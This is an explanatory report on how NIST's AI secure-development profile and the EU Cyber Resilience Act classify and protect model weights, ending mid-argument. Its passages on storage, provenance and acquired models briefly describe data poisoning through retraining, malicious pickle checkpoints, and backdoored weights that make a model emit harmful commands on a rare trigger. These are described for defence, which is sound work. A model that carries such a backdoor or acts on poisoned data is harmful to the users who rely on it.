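# How cybersecurity frameworks and product security laws classify model weights

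## What model weights are and which rules reach them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. The weights, the model's architecture and the code that runs it together determine its outputs. Developers store weights in files, which they copy, sell and publish much as they do programs. But most security guidance and product laws were developed for software that people write, and it remains unsettled whether weights are software, data, configuration or something else.

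The two texts that matter most here are American guidance and a European law. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts the secure-development catalogue of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to AI models, and is numbered NIST SP 800-218A. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), sets security requirements for software and hardware supplied in the EU.

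If a weights file is software under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), anyone who supplies it commercially in the EU under their own name may have all of a manufacturer's duties for it, including assessing its risks and fixing its flaws for years. If the file is only data, those duties fall on whoever sells a product that contains it, and there may be no one responsible under the CRA for a file distributed on its own.

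### A neuron with three numbers

The basic unit of a neural network, the artificial neuron, does simple arithmetic. Suppose a mail filter consists of one neuron with two inputs. The first input is 1 if the message contains a link, the second is 1 if the sender is unknown, and each is 0 otherwise. The neuron multiplies the inputs by the weights 0.6 and 0.4, adds the results, and flags the message if the sum is above a threshold of 0.5.

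A message with a link from a known sender scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the filter flags it. A message without a link from a stranger scores 0.4 and passes. The filter therefore flags every message that has a link.

If the first weight changes from 0.6 to 0.3 and everything else stays the same, a link from a known sender gives 0.3 and passes. A link from a stranger gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the filter flags it. The rule has become "flag links from strangers", although the program's code has not changed.

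The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which here is to multiply two inputs by their weights, add the results and compare the sum with a threshold. The weights are the numbers the plan uses to multiply the inputs. The threshold is usually learned too, and people count it as a weight. A loader is the program that reads these numbers from a file into memory and puts each in its place. Inference means running the loaded model on a new input. In training, another program runs the model on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Large language models have billions of weights, stored in arrays called tensors. They also multiply and add, but they mostly use smoother functions than a hard threshold. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes.

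On disk, the filter's weights look like data. They are three numbers that no processor executes, and they have no effect until a loader fits them into an architecture. The weights alone also do not determine the filter's behaviour. If the architecture multiplied the two weighted inputs instead of adding them, the same file would give a filter that never flags anything, because 0.6 × 0.4 is only 0.24.

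The same numbers look like code when judged by their effect, since changing one of them altered the filter's rule just as rewriting an "if" statement would have. Editing a settings file can also change how a program behaves, and Booth and colleagues give weights as an example of "configuration parameters", whereas the CRA defines software in terms of "computer code". But a settings file usually has labels that an administrator can read. A person can work out by hand what a change to one of three weights did, but nobody can do this for a model with billions of them. An attacker who alters the weights of a large model may therefore leave nothing that a reviewer would recognise as an alteration.

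### Five forms in which a model reaches a user

The same weights can travel in very different packaging. Five forms cover most cases:

- Bare tensor file: the arrays with their names and dimensions, plus at most some descriptive text. The safetensors format, from the AI company Hugging Face, is the usual example. The user has to get the architecture code and a loader from somewhere else.
- Executable checkpoint: a saved copy of a model in a format that can hold program objects as well as numbers. Formats built on pickle, the Python language's tool for saving objects, work this way. Opening such a file with an unguarded loader can run whatever code someone has put in it.
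- Packaged model file: weights together with the configuration (how many layers, how to split text into units) and often a prompt template, the fixed text that the software wraps around the user's words. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, is one.
- Product with the model built in: a phone app or security camera that arrives with the weights inside. The buyer may not know that there is a model at all.
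- Remote access through an API (application programming interface): the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user's program sends a request and gets back an output.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, normally use one or more of the first three forms. An executable checkpoint can contain ordinary code, whether or not the weights themselves count as code. A bare tensor file is the hard case because it contains only the weights, whose classification is disputed.

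Users who access a model remotely never receive its weights. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's final guidance on the CRA, software must reach users so that they can operate it on their side to be covered, and software that runs remotely regularly falls outside the regulation. Remote processing is still covered if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer designed the processing software or had it designed. A photo app that sends each picture to its maker's own model for sorting could therefore bring that model into scope.

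### Voluntary guidance and binding law

NIST publishes advice that organisations outside government may follow or ignore. Booth and colleagues describe their NIST document as "not a checklist to follow" and expect organisations to pick the practices that suit their own risks and budgets. No regulator fines a company for leaving one out. ETSI, a European standards body, has published similarly voluntary security requirements for AI. Contracts can still make these practices binding. Booth and colleagues suggest that the buyer and producer of an AI system agree on who will carry out each practice and how they will attest to it. The buyer can then hold the producer to that agreement.

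The CRA is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without needing a national law, although each state sets its own penalties within the regulation's limits.

Some documents fall between the two because they bind nobody but influence how authorities apply the law. The Commission published one of these, its guidance on the CRA (C(2026) 5252), on 27 July 2026. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the regulation with authority, but the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that national authorities and the private bodies that assess products are likely to look to the guidance for a consistent reading. The guidance does not explain how the CRA fits together with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, though Orrick reports that later guidance may do so.

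Harmonised standards are another intermediate case. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and manufacturers don't have to follow them. But once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a product that meets it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

### How EU product law works

The CRA follows a pattern that the EU also uses for toys, machinery and radio equipment. Legislators set general goals, and manufacturers prove that their products meet them. National authorities check products afterwards rather than licensing them before sale.

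The goals are the essential requirements in Annex I. The first part covers the product, which must, for example, come without known exploitable vulnerabilities, have secure default settings, and protect data, programs and configuration against unauthorised changes. The second part covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities after release. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, which determines how each of the product requirements applies, and must explain in writing why it considers any of them inapplicable. It must also set a support period for handling vulnerabilities, which must last at least five years unless people will use the product for less time.

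The next step is conformity assessment, which verifies that the product meets the requirements. For most products, the manufacturer may do this itself, which the regulation calls internal control. The rules are stricter for "important" products, which the European Union lists in two classes. In class I, which includes browsers, password managers and operating systems, a manufacturer may assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent. Class II products, which include hypervisors (programs that run several operating systems on one machine), always need an outside assessor or a European security certificate. Neither class lists AI models as such, and the nearest entry is the smart home virtual assistant, in class I. A model that counted as a product by itself would therefore normally go through self-assessment.

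The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the product's compliance, and adds the CE marking. For software, the marking goes on the declaration or the product's website. The manufacturer keeps the technical file for at least ten years.

Market surveillance means checking products after they reach the market. National authorities can demand internal documentation, order a manufacturer to correct a fault, and have a product withdrawn or recalled. They also run coordinated sweeps of whole product categories, and inspectors may buy products under a cover identity. Breaches of the essential requirements or of the manufacturer's main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Some of these powers are hard to apply to weights. Withdrawal can stop further downloads from an official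 page, but a recall means getting the product back from its users, and it is unclear how that would work for a file that thousands of people have copied.

### Placing on the market

Many of these duties apply from when a product is placed on the market, meaning it is first supplied in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. The recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, list signs of commercial activity besides a price, such as using free software as a platform to earn money from other services, or requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer may offer a non-compliant test version of unfinished software for a limited period if it is visibly marked as non-compliant.

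The rule for when a product is placed on the market applies to each physical unit separately, which makes little sense for downloads. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* therefore treats the manufacturer of downloadable software as supplying a practically infinite number of copies at once. In the draft's example, a company first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028, and a copy bought on 15 January still counts as placed on the market on 1 January, like the earliest copies. A later version 1.0.1 keeps the same date unless it is a substantial modification, which is a change that affects compliance with the product requirements or alters the intended purpose.

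Orrick describes the same approach in the final text and also says that versions of a program are separate products if they differ in their components, configuration or enabled functions. AI developers often publish one model in several sizes, and in compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. If weights are products at all, one such release might contain a dozen of them.

### The timetable

The CRA takes effect in stages and, as of 5 December 2026, applies only in part. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its reporting platform the same day, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

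The standards are further behind. The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* counted 17 draft product standards from ETSI under public enquiry in the summer. In November, cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today* still listed the product-specific standards as forthcoming. If no usable standard or equivalent exists when the main duties start, makers of class I products will have to use an outside assessor.

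| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | July 2024 | Voluntary outside government | Published in final form |
| CRA | In force since 10 December 2024 | Binding | Rules on assessment bodies apply since 11 June 2026 and reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main duties apply from 11 December 2027 |
| Commission guidance, C(2026) 5252 | 27 July 2026 | Non-binding | Published; interplay with the AI Act left open |
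| ETSI product standards for the CRA | Public enquiry from August 2026 | Voluntary; presumption of conformity once cited in the Official Journal | Still expected in November 2026 |
| AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Binding | Duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025; high-risk rules follow on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

The two sets of CRA duties apply differently to products already on sale. If a maker first commercially offered a photo app with a built-in model for download in March 2026, the reporting duty covers that version now, but the main duties will apply only if the maker substantially modifies it on or after 11 December 2027. Security cameras with the same model inside count separately, so a unit that the maker first supplies in 2028 has to comply in full, even if the design and the weights are years old.

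## How NIST's secure-development guidance treats weights

NIST's advice on weights supplements an older catalogue for ordinary software, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). The edition it builds on is NIST's *SSDF Version 1.1*, from February 2022, which has four groups of practices:

- Prepare the Organization (PO): decide on security requirements, roles, tools and protected work environments for development.
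- Protect Software (PS): prevent theft and tampering, and give customers a way to check that their copy is genuine.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): design, write, build and test software so that it reaches users with few vulnerabilities.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): find the flaws that remain after release, fix them and look for their causes.

Each group contains numbered practices, and each practice contains tasks, so PS.1.1 is the first task of the first practice under Protect Software. The tasks describe results, and NIST offers methods only as examples, so a developer can use a better one.

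SP 800-218A is a "profile", a version of the framework adapted to a particular use. It rates each task as high, medium or low priority and adds items specific to AI. A recommendation (R) is something an organisation should do, a consideration (C) is something it should think about doing, and a note (N) only gives information. Booth and colleagues also tag every task they reworded or added, so readers can see where they thought a model needed something that a program does not.

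The profile covers gathering data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and building it into other software. It leaves out the deployment and operation of finished systems. One recommendation seems to go beyond this scope, because it applies least privilege (giving each person or program only the access it needs) to models wherever they are "stored or executed".

### Parameters, code and data

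In their introduction, Booth and colleagues describe a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data" as a challenge particular to AI. Conventional security depends on that boundary. A bank's program adds up balances, and changing a balance does not change how the program adds. The bank can therefore protect the program with one set of controls, such as code review, and treat whatever customers type as untrusted data that must never run as code.

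A language model mixes data and instructions. Text that developers collect as data determines the weights, and the weights determine how the model responds. A user's message is also data, but it can work as an instruction. Booth and colleagues warn that models, their parameters and the data around them can form "closed loops" open to manipulation. If a company retrains its chatbot every month on conversations with customers, someone who repeats the same false claim in thousands of conversations may change the next month's weights without breaking into the company's systems.

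Besides the label "configuration parameters", the introduction uses the phrase "model weights and other training parameters". Neither label fits well, because both usually refer to settings that people choose, and nobody chooses the value of a weight. A configuration parameter might be how long a program waits for a reply, and a training parameter might be how far each training step may move the weights. The profile's glossary is more neutral. It defines a weight as a number within a model that helps determine its outputs, which leaves open whether a weight is code or data.

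Booth and colleagues also write that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, which could allow "undetectable execution of arbitrary code". They do not explain how, but there are at least two routes. An executable checkpoint could contain ordinary malicious code, which a scanner might find. The numbers in a bare tensor file could also make a model write a harmful command in response to some rare phrase, with much the same effect if the surrounding software carries out the model's commands. This second route is much harder to detect because the file contains no suspicious instructions.

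### Why weights are hard to rebuild

Software developers expect to know which version of a program they have, what went into it, and how to rebuild it. Booth and colleagues think developers can meet this expectation for the source code that defines a model's architecture and the code that builds the model's files. They concede that it is harder to meet for the weights, which do not exist in final form until training and fine-tuning are over. By then the developer may be unable to trace everything that happened during data collection, processing and training.

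For ordinary software, NIST suggests checking the source code and compiling a fresh copy from it if a company can't confirm where a compiled program came from. NIST also gives reproducible builds as an example of good practice. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so a difference between two copies is a reason to suspect tampering.

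Repeating a training run rarely produces identical weights. The weights usually start as random numbers, the program shuffles its examples, and many processors add up results in an order that can vary between runs. The order affects the total because computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow. Developers can fix the random choices and the order of addition, though this usually slows training. Anyone repeating the run would also need the original data, code and compatible hardware, and enough money to train the model again. An outsider who retrains a model and gets different weights has learned almost nothing about whether somebody tampered with the published ones.

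Booth and colleagues recommend applying the usual practices fully where possible and as far as feasible elsewhere, and documenting which parts of the model the practices do not cover. A buyer could ask for that record. The recommendation is easy to meet, though, because a developer who can no longer trace half the training data to its source can comply by documenting the gap.

### Storage and access

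For an ordinary program, PS.1.1 means storing source code, executable code and "configuration-as-code" (settings kept in files and managed like source code) so that only authorised people and tools can access them. NIST's examples include a repository that records who made each change, approval of changes by the code's owner, and cryptographic hashes, which are short values computed from a file and used to detect changes to it. Code meant to be public may need protection only against alteration and loss.

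Booth and colleagues keep the wording of this task and recommend that secure code storage also include models, weights, training pipelines and reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. They add that these elements can be stored in different places and in different ways. This flexibility is sensible because tools built to track lines of text handle a 14-gigabyte file of numbers poorly.

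The guidance restricts access to weights more tightly than access to source code. One recommendation reads "Permit indirect access only to model weights", and a consideration suggests preventing all human access. The guidance doesn't define indirect access, but an obvious example is a service that runs the model for employees without letting them copy the file. Programmers have to read source code to maintain it, and NIST's examples rely on a second person reading each change. Most people who work on a model never need to open its weights, so keeping them away from the file disrupts their work little and makes theft harder. But a strict reading of the recommendation would hinder researchers who study how a model works internally.

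The recommendation on indirect access also does not account for open-weight models. Once the developer has published the weights, the recommendation can apply only to unreleased versions and to the original copy, which still needs protection against tampering.

NIST SP 800-218A adds two tasks that the SSDF does not have. The first, PS.1.2, is to protect the data used for training, testing, fine-tuning and "aligning" a model, meaning adjusting it to behave as its developer intends. Unlike an ordinary program's test data, a model's training data shapes the finished product, so an attacker who can edit it may be able to change the model without touching the weights file. Later checks for tampering would not detect the change, because the developer's own training run produced the weights. SP 800-218A recommends continuously monitoring the data's integrity, and its confidentiality if it is not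 public. A separate new practice, PW.3, has developers look for signs of poisoned data before they use it.

PS.1.3, "Protect all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorized access ...", is the only task with weights in its title. Developers should keep weights apart from training data, restrict access during development, and continuously monitor the weights for changes. Booth and colleagues also advise monitoring confidentiality, but only for closed models. They suggest further protection in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures, air-gapped environments (computers with no connection to outside networks) and multi-party authorisation, which prevents one employee from approving an action alone.

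All three tasks have high priority. A company that already follows PS.1.1 for its source code has a repository and access rules to build on, but it probably has no control that prevents most of its staff from copying a particular file. Together, PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 encourage it to build such a control.

### Releases and their history

PS.2.1 covers the information a developer gives customers to verify a release. For an ordinary program, NIST suggests posting hashes on a well-secured website and signing the code with a certificate from an established authority, so that the customer's operating system can check the signature before the program runs. Booth and colleagues extend this to hashes or signatures for a model and its components, artifacts and documentation, and give it medium priority. However, an operating system does not normally check a weights file, because the file is opened by another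 program rather than run itself. Either the program that loads the weights has to verify them, or the user has to do it by hand.

NIST's secure-development guidance also recommends digital signatures for changes to a model. A signature identifies who changed a piece of software or fine-tuned a model. A reviewer can read changed lines of code to see what they do, but nobody can read changed weights that way, so someone has to test the model to learn what the change did.

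PS.3.1 covers archiving each release so that developers can investigate flaws they discover later. For ordinary software, the developer stores the release files with read-only access and either stores the integrity information separately or signs it. For models, Booth and colleagues add records of the tools that prepared the data and supported training, the reasons for choosing the model, and the entire training process. They note that models may also need to be added to the organisation's asset inventory.

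The profile rates this task low, which seems inconsistent with its own remarks on reproducibility. A company can usually rebuild a lost compiled program from source, but it may never be able to reproduce lost weights exactly. The advice on storing training data for later is also weak, as it is only a consideration under PS.1.2 and applies "if feasible". Yet the profile notes, in the RV group, that reviewing this data later can help to find the cause of a flaw.

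PS.3.2 covers provenance, the record of where something came from and who has handled it. For ordinary software, a supplier collects this information for every component, for example in a software bill of materials (SBOM), and updates it when a component changes. For a model, Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the model, its components and its derivatives, along with the training libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build it. They only suggest considering whether to disclose where the training data came from, so a supplier could follow every recommendation under this task without telling its customers anything about the data.

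Under PS.3.2, developers should also track models trained on sensitive data, such as payment card details or health records, and decide whether only people already allowed to see the data should have access to them. This makes sense because models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data. A compiled program needs no similar rule because it does not normally contain the records its developers used for testing.

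### Using someone else's model

Most organisations that use a large model did not train it, so the tasks on acquired components probably matter to more readers than those on training. PW.4.1 encourages developers to reuse well-secured components instead of writing their own, and Booth and colleagues add that developers should consider using an existing model. PW.4.4, a high-priority task, covers checking the components that developers acquire.

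NIST's examples of checks on a software library include looking up known vulnerabilities, confirming that the library is still maintained, checking its signature, and reviewing or testing the code. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying an acquired model's integrity, provenance and security, then scanning and thoroughly testing it for vulnerabilities and malicious content.

The weak point comes when those checks are inconclusive. A company that doubts a compiled library may be able to read the source and rebuild it, but weights have no human-readable source, even if the architecture code is public. The company can compare the weights file with a hash from the original developer. This will reveal a swapped file, but not a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that was already there when the developer made the hash. The company can also test the model, but testing can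 miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

Booth and colleagues also suggest considering secure methods of "model serialization", which means writing a model to a file. The suggestion is easy to overlook because it appears in PW.6.1, among advice on compilers. A format that stores only tensors removes the risk that opening the file will run hidden code. They name no formats, however, and the item is only a consideration under a low-priority task. That priority seems too low for a company that downloads models from strangers, because choosing a safe format takes little effort and removes this risk altogether, whereas a scanner has to recognise each malicious file.

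### Code, data or something else

SP 800-218A has no single answer to what weights are. Its passages point in different directions:

| Passage | Treatment of weights or models | Class it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Weights are an example of configuration parameters | Configuration |
| PS.1.1 | Weights belong in secure code storage | Code |
| PS.1.3 | Weights have a task of their own, beside "configuration parameter data" | A separate asset |
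| PS.3.2 | Sensitive training data may limit who can use the model | Data |
| PO.5.3 | Weights, configuration parameters and training datasets are resources to monitor | A separate asset |
| PW.7.2 and PW.8.1 | Models go through code scanning and through tests of executable code | Code |

The evidence that NIST's guidance treats weights as code is weak. PS.1.1 puts weights in code storage, but Booth and colleagues include them, along with any other part of a model, because they need protection. A company can keep passwords and source code in the same safe without considering the passwords source code. The two PW tasks are also weak evidence, because Booth and colleagues put models under both PW.7, which covers code that people can read, and PW.8, which covers code that computers execute. People cannot read weights in that sense and no processor executes them directly, so Booth and colleagues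 more likely wanted models tested and used the headings the SSDF already had.

The evidence that the guidance treats weights as data comes mainly from practice PS.1. The SSDF's title for this practice refers to "All Forms of Code", which Booth and colleagues changed to "All Forms of Code and Data" when they added tasks on training data and weights. This suggests they did not think "code" would cover weights. However, they also recommend keeping weights separate from training data, and some of their recommendations for weights, such as indirect access, go beyond those for training data.

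In practice, the profile treats weights as a third kind of asset, alongside code and data. It applies some protections used for code, some used for data, and a few specific to weights. The label "configuration parameters" has little effect on this treatment. Outside the introduction, the profile mostly lists weights beside configuration parameters, as though they were different things.

The inconsistency matters to someone who copies a single passage into a contract, but not to an organisation that follows the whole profile, which covers weights several times. PW.4.4, for example, lists acquired components to verify, including datasets, reward models, adaptation layers (small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model) and configuration parameters, but it does not list weights by name. They are covered if they count as configuration parameters, as they do in the introduction, or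 as part of "an existing AI model". A supplier that delivers a bare tensor file and wants to avoid the duty could dispute both readings. A buyer can prevent that argument by adding "model weights" to the contract.

### The profile after Executive Order 14110

NIST wrote the profile because Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose serious risks to security or public safety. NIST held a workshop in January 2024 and published the final text that July. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

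The revocation did not cancel the profile by Booth and colleagues. The profile cites NIST's duties under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which the revocation did not affect, and at the end of May 2026 it was still on NIST's website without a withdrawal notice. But the profile's glossary takes several definitions from the revoked order, including those of "model weight" and "dual-use foundation model", and the profile describes its audience in the order's terms. These definitions are still usable as descriptions, but they no longer tie the profile to a wider federal programme for AI safety.

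A later executive order, 14306, directed NIST to update the underlying framework, the SSDF. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 December 2025, adds PO.6, on continuous improvement, and PS.4, on reliable updates. PS.4 includes testing each release, sending updates to some customers before others, and letting customers return to an earlier version while blocking unauthorised returns to a vulnerable one. These practices would suit models, since replacing a model's weights can change its behaviour in ways its users did not expect.

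However, the draft does not change how the 2022 version treats weights. PS.1 still covers only code, and the draft omits the 2024 profile's tasks on training data and weights. The profile supplements version 1.1, so it has no advice on applying PS.4 to a model. According to NIST slides, the final version was due by 31 March 2026, but in mid-April the December draft was still the newest item on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page.

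### Federal purchasing

The SSDF is voluntary, but for several years the US government required software suppliers to attest that they followed parts of it. Two Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda, M-22-18 and M-23-16, required federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers before using certain products. Producers used the Common Form, issued by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to attest that they followed specified secure-development practices from the SSDF.

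Even for ordinary software, the form required only a subset of the SSDF's practices, according to *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, which Lipner wrote for SAFECode, a software industry group. Lipner traced the selection to an executive order of May 2021. That order came three years before SP 800-218A, and the SSDF itself has no task on weights. The Biden administration also wanted to add the collection of these forms to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. The Trump administration dropped that plan before it ended the requirement itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

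On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Vought, rescinded both memoranda with M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). Vought criticises the old system as "unproven and burdensome" and as neglecting threats from insecure hardware. Each agency now sets its own assurance policies according to its risks. It may keep using the attestation form and may write contracts that require a supplier to provide an SBOM on request. Lipner disputes the complaint about burden, arguing that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF's requirements anyway.

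M-26-05 refers agencies to SP 800-218 for further information and options but does not mention SP 800-218A, the AI profile. An agency may still require the profile in a contract, for example by making a supplier follow PS.1.3, but the memo does not require it to. A supplier selling to several agencies may therefore face different demands about the same weights.

Classification matters for one mandatory part of the memorandum, which requires agencies to maintain a complete inventory of their software and hardware. The memorandum does not address models, so if an employee downloads a bare tensor file and runs it with a program already in the inventory, the agency has to decide whether the weights need their own entry. An agency that treats the file as data could leave it out and later be unable to find every computer that holds it. The profile's note on asset inventories supports listing the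 model, which takes little work.

NIST is also adapting its broader security guidance to AI. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", which would tailor the controls in SP 800-53, its general catalogue for information systems, to particular uses of AI. In December it opened a draft Cyber AI Profile for comment, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The overlays could matter more for weights inside government. Federal agencies have to select controls from SP 800-53 for their own systems, so the overlays could apply to weights running on an agency's servers, whereas SP 800-218A does not cover the operation of finished systems.

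## Whether weights are software under the Cyber Resilience Act

A company can follow NIST's guidance without deciding how to classify weights, because Booth and colleagues recommend protecting them in any case. The CRA, however, applies only to products with digital elements, and a weights file that a developer offers as a separate download is such a product only if the file is software. The regulation defines software as consisting of "computer code", and its definitions do not mention models or weights, so the answer depends on whether weights count as computer code.

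### From product to computer code

Article 3(1) of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) defines a product with digital elements as a software or hardware product with its remote data processing, including "software or hardware components being placed on the market separately". A component sold separately therefore counts as a product even if it is useful only as part of something else, such as an image-compression library that does nothing until a programmer builds it into an app.

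Weights can be a component only if they are already software or hardware, because Article 3(6) defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system. It is not enough that weights are useless until someone combines them with other things. Hardware means a physical system, or part of one, that can process, store or transmit digital data. A downloaded file is not physical, so weights would have to qualify as software.

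Article 3(4) defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". An electronic information system is any system that can process, store or transmit digital data, such as a laptop. A file that nobody has installed yet can presumably still be software, since otherwise apps in an app store would not count either. It is less clear whether weights consist of computer code, because the regulation does not define that term.

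"Consists of" is stricter than "includes", but nobody can apply it literally to a whole product. A phone app is software even though it contains icons, sounds and translated text as well as code. A file can therefore be software even if much of it is data. It presumably needs some code, however, and a bare tensor file has none unless the weights themselves count as code.

Whether a company that sells weights is supplying a product could depend on how it delivers them. In its March 2026 draft guidance, the European Commission treated a USB stick with software on it as the product, rather than the software alone. A USB stick can store digital data, so it is hardware whatever it contains. A company that sold bare weights on a stick under its own name would therefore be selling a product with digital elements, although an authority might regard the weights as mere contents, like the photographs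 on a memory card. If weights are data, the company would not be supplying a product if it offered the same file as a download.

Article 2(1) also requires that the product's intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable use include a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Under the Commission's draft, a sender must deliberately encode information in binary form and a receiver must be able to decode it, so an electrical signal that merely switches something on does not count. The law firm CMS gives a charging cable and an industrial sensor without a network interface as examples of products that do not meet this condition.

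Few weights files, if any, would fail the Act's connection requirement. A weights file, like a software library, has no network connection of its own, but the connection can be indirect, through a larger system that contains the product. Recital 9 lists files among the ways products can connect logically, along with network sockets and application programming interfaces. Most people run downloaded models on computers with internet access, and a supplier can foresee this even if its instructions recommend working offline.

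### How the Commission reads "computer code"

In the March draft, the European Commission wrote that computer code "can generally mean either" machine code or source code. Machine code consists of binary instructions that a processor executes directly. Source code consists of the instructions and statements that programmers write in a programming language, which another program has to compile (translate in advance) or interpret (process as it runs) before a computer can execute them. The Commission considered these differences irrelevant to whether the CRA applies.

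The draft illustrates the point with a company that licenses source code to a customer in a text file. The customer must adapt and compile the code before using it. The company is responsible for the code it supplied, but not for the customer's later changes. A file can therefore be software even if it cannot run as delivered.

The final guidance also covers both machine code and source code, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. *Securing the Intangibles*, a page the chipmaker Microchip wrote for its customers, gives the same two meanings but omits the word "generally". Without that word, weights would have to be either machine code or source code to count as computer code, whereas "generally" may leave room for a less usual kind.

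The guidance's list of covered products is similarly open-ended. In the final text, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the CRA can cover "a range of products", "including" standalone software such as apps, so a model's absence from such a list would not exclude it.

The March draft's passage on computer code does not mention weights. Orrick, Addleshaw Goddard, CMS and cyberresilienceact.eu have each summarised the final guidance, and none reports a decision about weights. Lawyers with technology clients would probably have noticed one, so its absence from the summaries is some evidence that the Commission did not address the question. This evidence is not conclusive, because the guidance runs to about 80 pages and all four summaries are short.

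### The case that bare weights are not code

The simplest argument against classifying weights as software is that they contain no instructions. No processor executes the mail filter's three numbers, and no compiler or interpreter translates them. The instruction to multiply is in the architecture code, which performs the same multiplications whatever numbers the file contains. This argument is strong because it relies on the everyday meaning of "computer code" and fits both meanings in the Commission's draft.

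It fits some models less well. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time, learned weights help determine which sub-networks process each piece of text. Changing the weights can therefore change which calculations take place, an effect that programmers usually achieve with an instruction such as "if". The architecture code still contains the instruction to pick the sub-networks with the highest scores, and the weights affect only those scores.

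The rest of the regulation also modestly supports the view that weights are not software. Recital 17 refers to openly shared "software and data", and Annex I lists data, programs and configuration separately among the things a product must protect. EU legislators evidently distinguished programs from data, yet they mentioned only code when they defined software. But recital 17 turns directly to open-source software without explaining what counts as data, so it can't settle whether weights are software or data.

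If every file that changes a computer's behaviour were code, the definition would also cover almost every file. The map in a navigation device determines the route it gives the driver, and a table of tax rates determines the total on an invoice. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted every publisher of tax tables to sign a declaration of conformity. A court that wanted to include weights but exclude maps would need a way to distinguish them. It might point out that a navigation device without a map still contains a method for finding routes, whereas a language model's architecture with random weights produces gibberish. However, this difference is one of degree, and Article 3(4) does not mention it.

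The size of the fines is another reason to read the definition of software narrowly. EU law requires rules that carry penalties to be clear enough for people to know in advance what they must do. A developer who read that definition and the Commission's draft could reasonably conclude that a file of numbers is neither machine code nor source code.

Copyright lawyers have faced a similar question, because copyright protects computer programs. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), which concerns American law, argues that training sets the values of weights without direct human authorship. It concludes that copying weights is not like copying a whole program in object code, the form that a computer runs. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) accepts that copyright can protect the code for training and running a model as a computer program,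 but calls the status of the weights an open question. It also explores the idea that weights contain a compressed copy of the training data, which would make them more like an archive than a program.

These papers are only weak evidence about the CRA. Copyright protects human expression, so it matters there whether a person chose the numbers. It should not matter to a security regulator, because a vulnerable program is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote it. Copyright law also offers some support for the opposite view. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* points out that American courts have treated copying object code as infringement even though people can't read it. Weights could therefore be unreadable and still be code.

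### The case that they are code

Suppose a programmer writes the mail filter as a single line, which flags a message if 0.6 × link + 0.4 × stranger is greater than 0.5. The whole line, including its numbers, is source code, and a company that sold it would be selling software. Now suppose the programmer moves the three numbers to a separate file and has the line read them from there. On the narrow reading, this turns the numbers from software into data, even though the filter works exactly as before.

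This is a good reason to doubt that code and data are sharply distinct, but it doesn't prove that weights are code. A programmer can also move a shop's prices from a program to a spreadsheet, and few people would call the spreadsheet code because the prices were once in the program.

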